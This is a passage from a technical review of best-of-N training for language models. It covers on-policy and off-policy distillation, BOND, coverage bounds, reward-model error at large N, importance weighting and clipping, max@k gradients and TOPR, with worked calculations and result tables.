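Thinking Machines also compared ways to improve a small model's mathematics, building on results from Alibaba's Qwen team. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades every token the student writes. The scores below are for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the compute figures exclude the compute used to reach each starting point.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Further compute |
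|---|---|---|
| Qwen's starting point: off-policy distillation | 55.0% | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU-hours |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU-hours |
| Thinking Machines' starting point: 400,000 off-policy prompts | 60% | – |
| Followed by off-policy training to 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | about 70% | 4.9 × 10²¹ operations |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 70% | 0.17 × 10²¹ operations |

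In its own experiment, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on answers that another model, QwQ-32B, had written for a public dataset. On-policy distillation then took about 150 updates, with four answers to each of 77,000 prompts. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter version, but the compute estimate assumes the larger teacher. By that estimate, on-policy distillation takes about 30 times less compute than the off-policy method if generating the off-policy dataset is counted, and about nine times less if the dataset already exists.

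The off-policy result of 70% was extrapolated, not measured in a completed run. The test, AIME 2024, also has only 30 problems, so a gain of ten points amounts to three problems. Xiong and colleagues left it out of their own evaluation because it was so small and gave noisy results.

More importantly for best-of-N, on-policy distillation changes both which model writes the answers and how much feedback each answer receives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the answers' source. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own answers, yet in Qwen's experiment it scored lower than on-policy distillation and took ten times as many GPU-hours, a difference that the source of the answers cannot explain.

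Thinking Machines tested the effect of feedback by training a model with reinforcement learning, then using it to teach a copy of its starting model. The copy reached the teacher's level in about 7 to 10 times fewer updates than reinforcement learning had needed, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Best-of-N gets one score per answer, as reinforcement learning usually does, so there is no reason to expect such savings from refreshing its candidates.

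### The price of fresh candidates

Sampling new answers from the model being trained is still slow, but a team does not have to do it after every update. Chen and colleagues found that generating new fine-tuning data at the start of each pass through the training set was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. Since generation takes most of the time in best-of-N training, making two updates on each batch of answers nearly halves the time per update.

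Sampling from the model being trained also wastes fewer candidates as the model improves. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that a verifier accepts more answers from an updated model than from the base model, and that a fixed pool contains a limited number of correct answers, which the learner eventually starts to overfit.

Large reinforcement learning systems already work with somewhat stale samples. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) notes that they often depart from the nearly on-policy conditions that GRPO assumes. Ritter and colleagues' off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and coding with fewer samples. This result weakens any claim that learning to reason requires fresh samples at every step, but their method was designed for old data, so the result does not show that plain best-of-N would work equally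 well on such data.

The compute spent sampling from the learner is hardest to justify on problems it almost never solves. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that these prompts need many samples before the verifier accepts one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) studies problems on which even 512 attempts usually fail, so ordinary on-policy training stalls. It samples from the base model until it finds one correct answer to each problem, then has the learner generate the rest of each attempt from the opening part of that answer. The long search is off-policy and happens only once.

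## How many reference candidates replace a fresh draw

A frozen reference model can replace the learner as the source of candidates if it draws enough extra ones. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the learner, after some training, solves it 30% of the time. Eight candidates from the reference model include a correct one 7.7% of the time, against 94.2% for eight from the learner. The reference model would need 284 candidates to match the learner's 94.2%, or about 35 for each candidate the learner draws.

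In general, if the reference model succeeds with probability p, then k of its candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. One candidate from a learner that succeeds with probability q fails with probability 1 − q. Setting these equal gives the number of reference candidates that replace one fresh draw:

k = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

| Reference model's success rate | Learner at 10% | Learner at 30% | Learner at 60% | Learner at 90% |
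|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 22 |
| 1% | 10 | 35 | 91 | 229 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 356 | 916 | 2,301 |

The right-hand column makes fresh candidates look more useful than they are, because a learner that already solves a problem 90% of the time gains little from another solution. A correct answer also stays correct, so a team has to search the reference model's output only once. If the alternative is eight fresh candidates on every pass through the training set, drawing 284 reference candidates once means generating fewer candidates overall after about 36 passes. A team that reuses its pool over several training runs could plausibly make that many passes. For a problem that the reference model solves 0.1% of the time, reaching that point would take more than 350 passes.

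### Small rounds in place of one large draw

If the learner's higher success rate comes from earlier rounds of best-of-N training, Sessa and colleagues' rule for repeated rounds also determines how many reference candidates those rounds are equivalent to.

As before, let F(y) be the chance that one candidate from the reference model scores no higher than answer y. The best of M candidates scores no higher than y with probability F(y)^M. If a learner reproduces this distribution perfectly, F(y)^M is also the chance that a single candidate from the learner scores no higher than y. The best of N such candidates then does so with probability

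(F(y)^M)^N = F(y)^(MN)

This is the best-of-MN distribution of the original reference model. With a verifier, the chance of failure follows the same algebra, falling from 1 − p to (1 − p)^M and then to (1 − p)^(MN).

Rounds therefore multiply, while the number of candidates only adds up. For a reference model with a 10% success rate and N = 4, the rule gives:

| Rounds | Fresh candidates used per prompt | Success rate after training | Success rate of one draw of the same size from the reference model | Reference candidates needed to match |
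|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 81.5% | 57.0% | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 99.9% | 71.8% | 64 |

Three rounds of four do the work of 64 reference candidates with only 12.

The rule assumes the learner matches the winners' distribution exactly in each round. If training closes only half the gap each time, the learner ends at about 66% instead of 99.9%. The rule also assumes the scores are right, which is reasonable for a good verifier but not for a reward model.

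The least obvious assumption is that improvement carries over from one prompt to another. With 1,000 such prompts and four candidates each, about 656 prompts have no correct candidate in the first round. Their candidates all score zero, so comparing them gives the learner no information about how to improve. The learner can improve on these 656 prompts only through what it learns from the other 344.

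The saving from 64 candidates to 12 over three rounds comes entirely from generalisation to problems the learner has not yet solved. A learner that memorised every solution it found, but still had a 10% chance per candidate on every unsolved problem, would solve 71.8% of the problems after three rounds, exactly as many as with 12 candidates from the frozen reference model.

This makes the rule least reliable at low success rates, where the predicted savings are largest. With a success rate of 0.1%, six rounds of four would in theory raise the learner to 98.3%, using 24 candidates per prompt instead of 4,096. But the first round would produce correct answers to only about four prompts in 1,000, and training on those answers would have to help the learner with the other 996.

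### BOND's moving anchor

Sessa and colleagues built a training method around the composition rule. In their method, BOND (Best-of-N Distillation), the learner imitates the best-of-n answers of an "anchor", a copy of the model that stays fixed for a while and then moves. The iterative version works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the reference model, one to serve as the learner and the other as the anchor.
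2. Draw candidates from the anchor and train the learner towards the anchor's best-of-n distribution, with a small n such as 2 or 4.
3. After a set number of updates, copy the learner's weights into the anchor.
4. Go back to step 2.

The anchor is an off-policy sampler until it is next replaced with a copy of the learner. In the first experiment this happened every 1,000 updates, so the candidates could come from a model up to 1,000 updates behind the learner. With n = 2, ten replacements would correspond to best-of-1,024 from the original model if the learner matched its target every time.

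Half of the training in step 2 is fine-tuning on the anchor's winners (the forward KL). The other half (the reverse KL) rewards the learner's own answers according to how they rank against 16 answers from the anchor. BOND's results are therefore evidence about moving the sampler, but they don't show how well plain best-of-N training would do with the same schedule.

The researchers tested this on summarising news articles with T5, an older Google language model. With a fixed reference model and N of 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller N. With a moving anchor, the reward kept rising, faster for n = 4 than for n = 2. But at any given KL divergence from the original model, the two versions had essentially the same reward. Moving the anchor let the learner move further from the original model along the same reward–KL curve, which is roughly what the composition rule predicts.

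Apart from the danger of exploiting the reward model's mistakes, Sessa and colleagues give two reasons not to choose a large N at the start. Sampling that many answers takes a lot of compute, and a large N magnifies errors in estimating an answer's rank, because the formula for the winner's distribution raises the rank to the power N − 1. If an answer beats 90% of the reference model's answers but is estimated from a small sample to beat 95%, the method overestimates its probability of winning by about 6% at N = 2 and roughly thirtyfold at N = 64.

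The practical version, J-BOND, uses only two samples from the anchor and one from the learner for each prompt. It fine-tunes on the better anchor sample and penalises the learner's sample by log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under the exact formula.

J-BOND also updates the anchor after every learner update, by averaging in a small fraction of the learner's weights. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, a fraction of 2% raised reward as much as copying the learner's weights to the anchor every 50 updates, with less drift from the reference model.

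The method still generates new samples throughout training. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive" for this reason and propose an alternative that approximates its end point with less computation. They also prove that repeating exact best-of-N converges, provided the starting model gives every answer some probability. Under the composition rule, the probability of any answer that is not top-ranked shrinks to zero over repeated rounds, because its F(y) is below 1. Mixing some of the original model back in at each round balances beating other answers against staying close to the reference model.

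### The minimum number of reference candidates

In the theory of sampling, the reference model is limited by its coverage, which is how much probability it gives to the answers the learner needs. One measure of coverage is M, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under some better target model to its probability under the reference model. A large M means poor coverage. If the target gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model does, M is 1/p, which is 100 for a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time.

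Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that poor coverage sets a minimum number of samples. For any M of at least 2, they construct a problem on which every method that works by sampling from the reference model and scoring the results needs at least M samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to the target. This holds even with a perfect reward model.

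Best-of-N comes close to this minimum, as a comparison with rejection sampling in its original statistical sense shows. Rejection sampling goes through the N candidates in order and accepts each with probability equal to its ratio divided by M. An accepted answer follows the target distribution exactly, and each candidate has a 1/M chance of acceptance overall. It rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at most exp(−N/M). Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate from the same pool, so it does at least as well when the scores are right.

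For M = 100, the chance of finding no good answer is about 37% with 100 candidates, 5% with 300 and 1% with 460. A team that wants to be nearly certain of finding one therefore needs several times M candidates.

Fresh sampling reduces M as training proceeds. When the learner's success rate rises from 1% to 30%, M falls from 100 to about 3.3, and the next batch needs far fewer candidates. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this effect for DPO. Write C for their measure of how poorly the starting model covers the target, and ε for the error that remains after training. They prove the following rates, leaving out constants:

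- A learner that uses only pairs from the starting model needs about C/ε² samples in the worst case.
- On-policy DPO needs about C × ln(1/ε) in total, if each batch is large enough.

At ε = 0.01, the factors multiplying C are 10,000 and 4.6. The gap grows as the learner approaches the target, which supports the view that a fixed pool is good enough for early progress but works poorly near the end of training.

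However, both rates contain C. The first on-policy batch also comes from the starting model, so it has to be large enough to overcome that model's poor coverage. With fresh sampling, later batches don't have to overcome it again. The result also assumes a simplified model in which a fixed set of features determines the learner's probabilities, and it concerns preference pairs, so the exact rates don't carry over to best-of-N.

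Kim and colleagues also show how to avoid the lower bound without relying only on fresh samples. Before training, they design a sampler that chooses especially informative pairs, then combine it with on-policy sampling. This hybrid needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on coverage. The lower bound therefore applies to data that the starting model happens to produce, and a team that can choose its off-policy data more carefully may avoid it.

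### Large N with an imperfect reward model

If the scores are exact, extra candidates cost compute but do no harm. With an imperfect reward model, they also bring more chances to select a mistake. Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error as the chance, ε, that it puts two random answers from the reference model in the wrong order. (A tie in only one of the two rankings counts as half an error.) They measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a new answer from the reference model. If the ratio never exceeds M, their proof shows that best-of-N's win rate falls short of the target's by at most

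(M + N) × ε + ½ exp(−N/M)

The exponential term is the risk of missing the good answers. The part that grows with N comes from the N-times limit, which also applies to the reward model's errors.

With M = 10 and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 24 percentage points at N = 8, 6 points at N = 40 and 41 points at N = 400. These are worst-case limits, but they show why an intermediate N can be best. The limits also apply to repeated rounds. Three perfectly learned rounds of best-of-4 use only 12 candidates per prompt but expose the learner to the reward model's errors as much as N = 64 would.

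An earlier paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), was less favorable to best-of-N. It also found that performance can fall when N is too large, but concluded that best-of-N can do worse than the best possible method even with the ideal N. The two papers' theorems don't contradict each other, because their assumptions differ in three ways.

One difference is that Huang and colleagues compare average reward, while Sriraman and Block compare win rates. An answer with a reward of 100 and an answer with a reward of 2 both beat an ordinary answer with a reward of 1, so they have the same win rate against it. Missing a few exceptional answers can therefore greatly lower the average reward while hardly changing the win rate.

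They also measure the reward model's error differently. Huang and colleagues use the average squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. Doubling every predicted reward changes this error but not best-of-N's choices. Conversely, a reward model with a small squared error can still rank nearly equal answers in the wrong order, so neither measure puts a useful limit on the other.

The remaining difference is in how coverage is measured. Huang and colleagues mainly use the average ratio over the target's answers, which can be small even when a few of those answers are extremely rare under the reference model. Their bound on the risk of missing good answers then shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. When they limit the largest ratio instead, they get an exponential term like Sriraman and Block's, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible result.

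When answers are simply right or wrong, the two papers mostly agree. A difference in win rate is then exactly half the difference in accuracy, so both papers have the same goal. The average and largest ratios are also equal, since both are 1/p. Both analyses support best-of-N with a well-tuned N, and under both, accuracy can still fall if N is too large. The disagreement matters more for open-ended tasks such as giving advice, where a team has to decide whether it cares about how often its answers win comparisons or how much better the winning answers are.

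In practice, whether a large N lowers accuracy depends heavily on the reward model that scores the answers. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to generate 8,192 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and selected from them with a reward model. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.6% lower, in relative terms, than with a single random answer. With a better one of 7 billion parameters, it was 13.1% higher.

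Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how a reward model can give correct answers higher scores on average and still pick worse answers as N grows. Best-of-N selects a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Average scores matter most when there are few candidates, but with many, the result depends more on the highest scores in each group, which favors the group whose scores are more spread out.

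If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the group's mean and σ its standard deviation. Suppose correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the greater spread. The wrong group's maximum catches up at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is nearly 3,000. Such a small change in spread makes so much difference that no single value of N can be safe for every reward model.

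Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of answers grew, pass@n, the chance that at least one of n answers is correct, kept rising, while best-of-N accuracy often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. If scores follow a bell curve, then even for a reward model whose accuracy approaches 100%, the error rate shrinks only as a power of N, not exponentially. The exchange rates at the start of this section can therefore be too optimistic when a reward model selects the answer, because it may not pick a correct answer even when there is one.

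Screening out unusual answers can reduce the damage. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge reliably, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. The researchers tried this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates:

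| Test | Reward model: best accuracy at any N | Reward model: accuracy at N = 512 | With penalty: best accuracy at any N | With penalty: accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems, but it also helped on the other two tests. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical answer did even better, reaching 22.1% at N = 512. The reward model was making the selection worse there, and a larger pool of reference candidates only created more opportunities for bad selections.

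## Reweighting off-policy candidates: bias and variance

A larger pool of off-policy candidates contains better winners, but they all still come from the sampler. Suppose the best of eight answers from the sampler uses algebra 80% of the time, while the best of eight from the learner would use it only 30% of the time. Fine-tuning on 10,000 of the sampler's winners teaches the learner to use algebra about 80% of the time. Variance, the chance difference between one sample and another, adds an error of only about 0.4 percentage points, because there are many winners and they all count equally. But if the aim is to improve on the learner's current behavior, the 80% target is wrong by 50 points. This error is bias, and collecting more winners does not reduce it.

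80% is the right answer for a team that wants to imitate the reference model's best-of-N. If the team wants the learner's own best-of-N instead, importance weights can in principle remove the bias, but they add variance, often so much that the corrected estimate is worse than the uncorrected one.

### The best-of-N weight

An importance weight makes the sampler's answers stand in for the learner's. If the learner gives an answer 30% of the time and the sampler gives it 10% of the time, each copy in the sampler's pool counts three times. In general, the weight is q(y)/m(y), the learner's probability of answer y divided by the sampler's. For any quantity f(y), such as the reward,

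Σ q(y) f(y) = Σ m(y) × [q(y)/m(y)] × f(y)

so a weighted average over the sampler's answers has the same expected value as a plain average over the learner's. This requires the sampler to give some probability to every answer that the learner might give.

Winners need a different weight, because an answer's chance of winning also depends on its competitors. If there are no ties and each individual answer is rare, as long answers are, Beirami and colleagues' formula for the chance that y wins simplifies to approximately

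N × m(y) × F_sampler(y)^(N−1)

where F_sampler(y) is the share of the sampler's answers that score lower than y. The learner's chance has the same form, with q(y) and F_learner(y). Dividing one by the other gives the weight for a stored winner:

weight = [q(y)/m(y)] × [F_learner(y)/F_sampler(y)]^(N−1)

Suppose the learner is twice as likely as the sampler to give a certain answer, and that answer beats 98% of the sampler's answers but only 90% of the learner's. With N = 8, the weight is 2 × (0.90/0.98)^7, or about 1.10. The learner would give this answer more often, but its other answers would also be more likely to beat it, and the two effects nearly cancel. With N = 64, the weight falls to about 0.009, because the learner's best of 64 would almost always be a better answer.

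A verifier produces ties, which change the formula. If the learner solves the problem with probability p_L and the sampler with probability p_S, and ties are broken at random, the weight for a correct winner is

[q(y)/m(y)] × [(1 − (1 − p_L)^N)/p_L] / [(1 − (1 − p_S)^N)/p_S]

Everything after q(y)/m(y) is the same for all correct answers to a prompt, so it changes the prompt's weight but not the relative weights of its correct answers.

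Both formulas require information that a stored pool does not contain. F_sampler is easy to estimate by counting how many of the sampler's answers score lower, but F_learner is harder. A team could draw new answers from the learner and score them, but with 100 answers, an estimate of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.03. Raising the estimate to the seventh power makes the error in the weight about 23%. A team with 100 learner answers to a prompt could also train on the best one instead. The alternative is to estimate F_learner from the sampler's answers, giving each an ordinary importance weight, but the noise in those weights adds to the noise in the winner's own weight.

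Computing the ratio q(y)/m(y) also requires the sampler's probability for the answer, and companies that sell access to a model often return only its text. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for a related task, which is to estimate from stored single answers how well a reference model's best-of-N answers would perform. The single answers and the best-of-N answers come from the same model, so its answer probabilities cancel and the weight depends only on each answer's rank. In a pool of 100 answers without ties, for example, the top answer wins in exactly 8% of all possible groups of eight. The probabilities don't cancel in this way when the learner and the sampler are different models.

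### Variance and answer length

A few large weights can dominate an estimate. The effective sample size measures this as

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is each answer's weight. Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.2, so the other three answers contribute almost nothing.

Even the rank weights of Schweisthal and colleagues have this problem when N is large. For rare answers without ties, the effective sample size is (2N − 1)/N² of the pool, or 23% at N = 8 and 3% at N = 64. Best-of-64 depends mostly on a few top-ranked answers, so most of the pool provides little information about it.

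Length is a much bigger problem when the answers come from a different model or another version of the same model. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average weight is 1. Then the logarithm of the weight of a T-token answer has variance Tσ², and the effective sample size is the number of answers times exp(−Tσ²).

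| Answer length | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 96% | 78% | 37% |
| 1,000 tokens | 67% | 8% | 0.005% |
| 5,000 tokens | 14% | 0.0004% | almost zero |

A standard deviation of 0.05 means that the two models typically differ by about 5% in the probability of a token. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 stored answers to about 82 equally weighted ones. The 1% of answers with the largest weights carry about 23% of the total weight. If the weights of four such answers are multiplied together, as in some best-of-N methods, the effective sample size falls to about 0.005% of the actual sample size, or one in 22,000.

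Real token ratios are not independent or normally distributed. Both models are nearly certain of many tokens, so most of the difference between them may come from a few tokens where several continuations were plausible. The calculation still shows why a correction that works for short answers can fail for long chains of reasoning.

The same problem has appeared in reinforcement learning experiments. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, general reasoning and tool use, using answers from older versions of the learner. When the answers were old enough, a few of them dominated each update, and a low effective sample size predicted when training would collapse. Plain fine-tuning on winners gives every winner the same weight, so it cannot collapse for this reason.

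### What clipping, capping and token weights give up

The simplest way to reduce the variance is to cap the weights, a method called truncated importance sampling. In the 1,000-token example, capping every weight at 2 raises the effective sample size from 8% to 44%. It also removes about 42% of the total weight, all of it from the answers with the highest probability under the learner relative to the sampler. The capped estimate is therefore biased towards the sampler's distribution. Lowering the cap reduces the variance further but increases this bias.

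PPO and GRPO use a different kind of limit, called clipping. They stop learning from a sample once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. With the common setting of 0.2, this happens when a good sample's ratio exceeds 1.2 or a bad sample's ratio drops below 0.8. Clipping works well for a few updates on recent samples. With older samples, many ratios are outside these limits before the update begins, so much of the data has no effect.

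Another option is to weight each token separately, using only that token's ratio. At σ = 0.05, the effective sample size for a single token is 99.75%, however long the answer is. But a token's ratio corrects only for the choice of that token given the earlier text, not for how likely the learner is to write that text. Suppose the sampler starts 90% of its solutions with algebra and the learner now starts 90% of its own with geometry. Token weights can correct the opening choice, but about 90% of the training on later steps will still come from solutions that start with algebra.

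Numerical errors can make clipping worse. The generating and training software can calculate different probabilities for the same token, so ratios can differ from 1 even when the current model generated the answers. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed capped weights as a remedy, and several open-source training libraries adopted them. But *IsoExec* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for generating answers, describes a training run at the company Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. When both programs calculated exactly the same probabilities, clipping discarded nothing and training remained stable.

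*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ryabinin, 2026) attributes most of this instability to a small bias that accumulates at every step. When the learner writes its own tokens, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because its effects on different tokens cancel. When the tokens come from another source, these effects don't quite cancel, so the constant moves the learner towards or away from the sampler. Ryabinin subtracts the average effect that remains. In tests on models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters that generated answers at reduced numerical precision, this correction alone matched or beat methods based on importance weights. With outdated samples, combining the correction with importance weights worked better than importance weights alone.

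Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularized Score Centering* that the correction can still fail when the learner has moved far from the sampler. They add a penalty that keeps the learner's next-token probabilities close to the sampler's. This makes the data more reliable but limits how far the learner can improve before the sampler is refreshed.

### An off-policy gradient for the best of k answers

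The variance problem gets worse when the training objective itself involves several answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do well on max@k, the average of the highest score among k answers. Unlike a model trained on best-of-N winners, a model trained for max@k will still generate k answers when someone uses it, so a few can be bad if another is excellent.

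With fresh samples, the gradient (the direction in which training should change the weights) is the average of

max(r₁, …, r_k) × Σ ∇ log q(yᵢ)

over groups of k answers. Every answer in a group gets credit for the group's best score. To use the data fully, the method generates n answers, considers every possible group of k, and adds up each answer's credit.

Suppose three programs pass 0%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k = 2. The best scores in the three possible pairs are 50%, 100% and 100%. Each program's credit is the sum of the best scores in its two pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so both weaker programs get 0.5 and the best one gets 0.67. The program that passes half the tests gets no more credit than the one that passes none, because each is in one pair whose best score is 50% and one pair with the perfect program.

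When the answers come from an older model, each group needs a weight equal to the product of its k ratios:

ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_k, where ρᵢ = q(yᵢ)/m(yᵢ)

This multiplication leaves an effective sample size of 0.005% in the four-answer example. Bagirov and colleagues also consider the exact sum over groups to require too much computation, but variance is the more serious obstacle, since the eight answers per prompt in their experiments form at most 70 groups of a given size.

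They avoid the product by assuming that every ratio is close to 1. Writing each as 1 + δᵢ, with δᵢ small, they replace the product with

1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k

For four ratios of 1.05, the exact product is 1.216 and the approximation is 1.20, but for four ratios of 3, the exact product is 81 and the approximation is only 9. The error is worse for four ratios of 0.1, where the exact product is 0.0001 and the approximation is −2.6, so a group that the learner would almost never produce has a large effect in the wrong direction. The published code limits each δ to a fixed range, which prevents extreme values but adds bias.

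The assumption suits the experiments, which made three passes over each batch of answers and limited answers to 256 tokens. Even so, the ratio for a 256-token answer stays within about 10% of 1 only if the per-token ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.006. An unrelated sampler would differ from the learner by much more than this. If its tokens were on average 10% less probable under the learner than under the sampler, a 256-token answer would have a ratio of about two trillionths. Almost every δ would then be at the limit set by the code, and the correction would be the same for a slightly unlikely answer as for an impossible one.

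Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 programming problems from CodeContests. They tested it on 276 other CodeContests problems and on four datasets not used in training. The scores below are the average share of tests passed, either by one program or by the best of 128. "On-policy objective" is the comparison method that scored best on the most datasets. It uses the gradient without the correction for old samples.

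| Test | Programs | Before training | On-policy objective | Off-policy objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 31.7% | 38.9% | 37.0% |
| CodeContests | 128 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 26.6% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 128 | 59.8% | 57.9% | 61.6% |
| LiveBench | 1 | 15.8% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| LiveBench | 128 | 24.1% | 28.0% | 27.8% |
| CodeForces | 1 | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
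| CodeForces | 128 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 25.5% |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 1 | 7.0% | 16.0% | 14.6% |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 128 | 61.9% | 67.3% | 71.0% |

The off-policy objective had the best result for 128 programs on every set except LiveBench. On CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, every other method lowered the best-of-128 score from its level before training, while the off-policy objective raised it by only 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points. Some of its advantage may come from taking several passes over each batch. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no max@k objective, scored 58.6% on LiveCodeBench for 128 programs with one pass over each batch and 60.8% with three.

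These experiments gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. With partial credit, ordinary GRPO raised the share of fully correct single answers on CodeContests from 21.1% to 25.7%, but with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the share fell to 9.2%. The results may therefore not carry over to mathematics, where a verifier usually checks only the final answer.

Fresh samples also give noisy max@k gradients. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) found that subtracting a better baseline from the credits reduced the gradient's variance by an average of 77.4% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used only on-policy samples, and the importance weights in an off-policy version would add to the remaining noise.

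### Pushing down stored bad answers

Best-of-N training wastes most of what the sampler generated because it ignores the losing candidates. Training on them with a negative reward is risky if they are old. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, and the learner trains on stored answers with no importance weights. Raising log q(y) for a correct answer increases the objective only until log q(y) reaches zero, but lowering it for a wrong answer increases the objective without limit. Reducing a wrong answer's probability from 0.01% to 0.0001% increases the objective as much as reducing it from 1% to 0.01%.

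On-policy training does not have this problem, because an answer the learner has almost stopped giving rarely appears in the next batch. A stored wrong answer keeps appearing at the same rate, so training keeps lowering its probability long after the learner has mostly stopped giving it, and the weights become more and more extreme. As with DPO on AlpacaFarm, the lost probability can go to nonsense instead of correct answers.

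Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, solve this by treating correct and wrong answers differently. Their method, TOPR, is easiest to understand from the weights that different methods give to a stored answer:

| Method | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers (RFT) | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance weights | q/m | q/m |
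| Capped importance weights | q/m, at most 1 | q/m, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | q/m, at most 1 |

If the learner becomes ten times less likely than the sampler to give a wrong answer, TOPR reduces that answer's weight to 0.1. Training therefore suppresses the answer less as it becomes rarer, and Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has an upper limit. Any fixed minimum weight above zero would remove this guarantee.

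TOPR gives correct answers their full weight, exactly as RFT does. If the learner rarely gives a good answer, an importance weight would make it learn that answer very slowly, even though this is the kind of answer it most needs to learn. Keeping the full weight speeds up learning but biases the learner towards the sampler's correct answers.

The researchers tested TOPR with Llama 3 8B. They drew 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 32 to each MATH problem from the starting model, then trained on them in a single pass without drawing new ones. On GSM8K, REINFORCE without correction improved at first but then produced mostly unusable output. PPO stopped improving as its samples moved outside the clipping limits. DPO did better than both, but worse than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

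The comparison closest to best-of-N used TOPR on the correct answers alone. Training remained stable, but accuracy was substantially lower than when wrong answers were included, especially on problems that the model rarely solved. In further tests, accuracy was highest when correct answers made up about 10% to 20% of the training signal, and it dropped markedly above 50%. Xiong and colleagues found weaker evidence for using wrong answers when training on fresh samples, where RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO.

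Under normal settings, capping the weights mattered less than the theory might suggest. Full importance weights did as well as TOPR on GSM8K, because a standard limit on the size of each update counteracted the growing gradients. When the researchers relaxed that limit and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%, TOPR still improved on the starting model, but full importance weights made it worse, increasing the share of its answers with bad reasoning from 12% to 31%. Capping the weights on both kinds of answer gave a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR, but failed when correct answers were scarce.

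TOPR also worked over several rounds, each starting with new samples from the latest model. One version drew 64 candidates per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. It reached 79.6% on GSM8K, against 75.4% when the researchers chose examples uniformly. Keeping one correct answer per problem resembles best-of-N training, and it prevented easy problems from dominating. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when correct answers were still rare.

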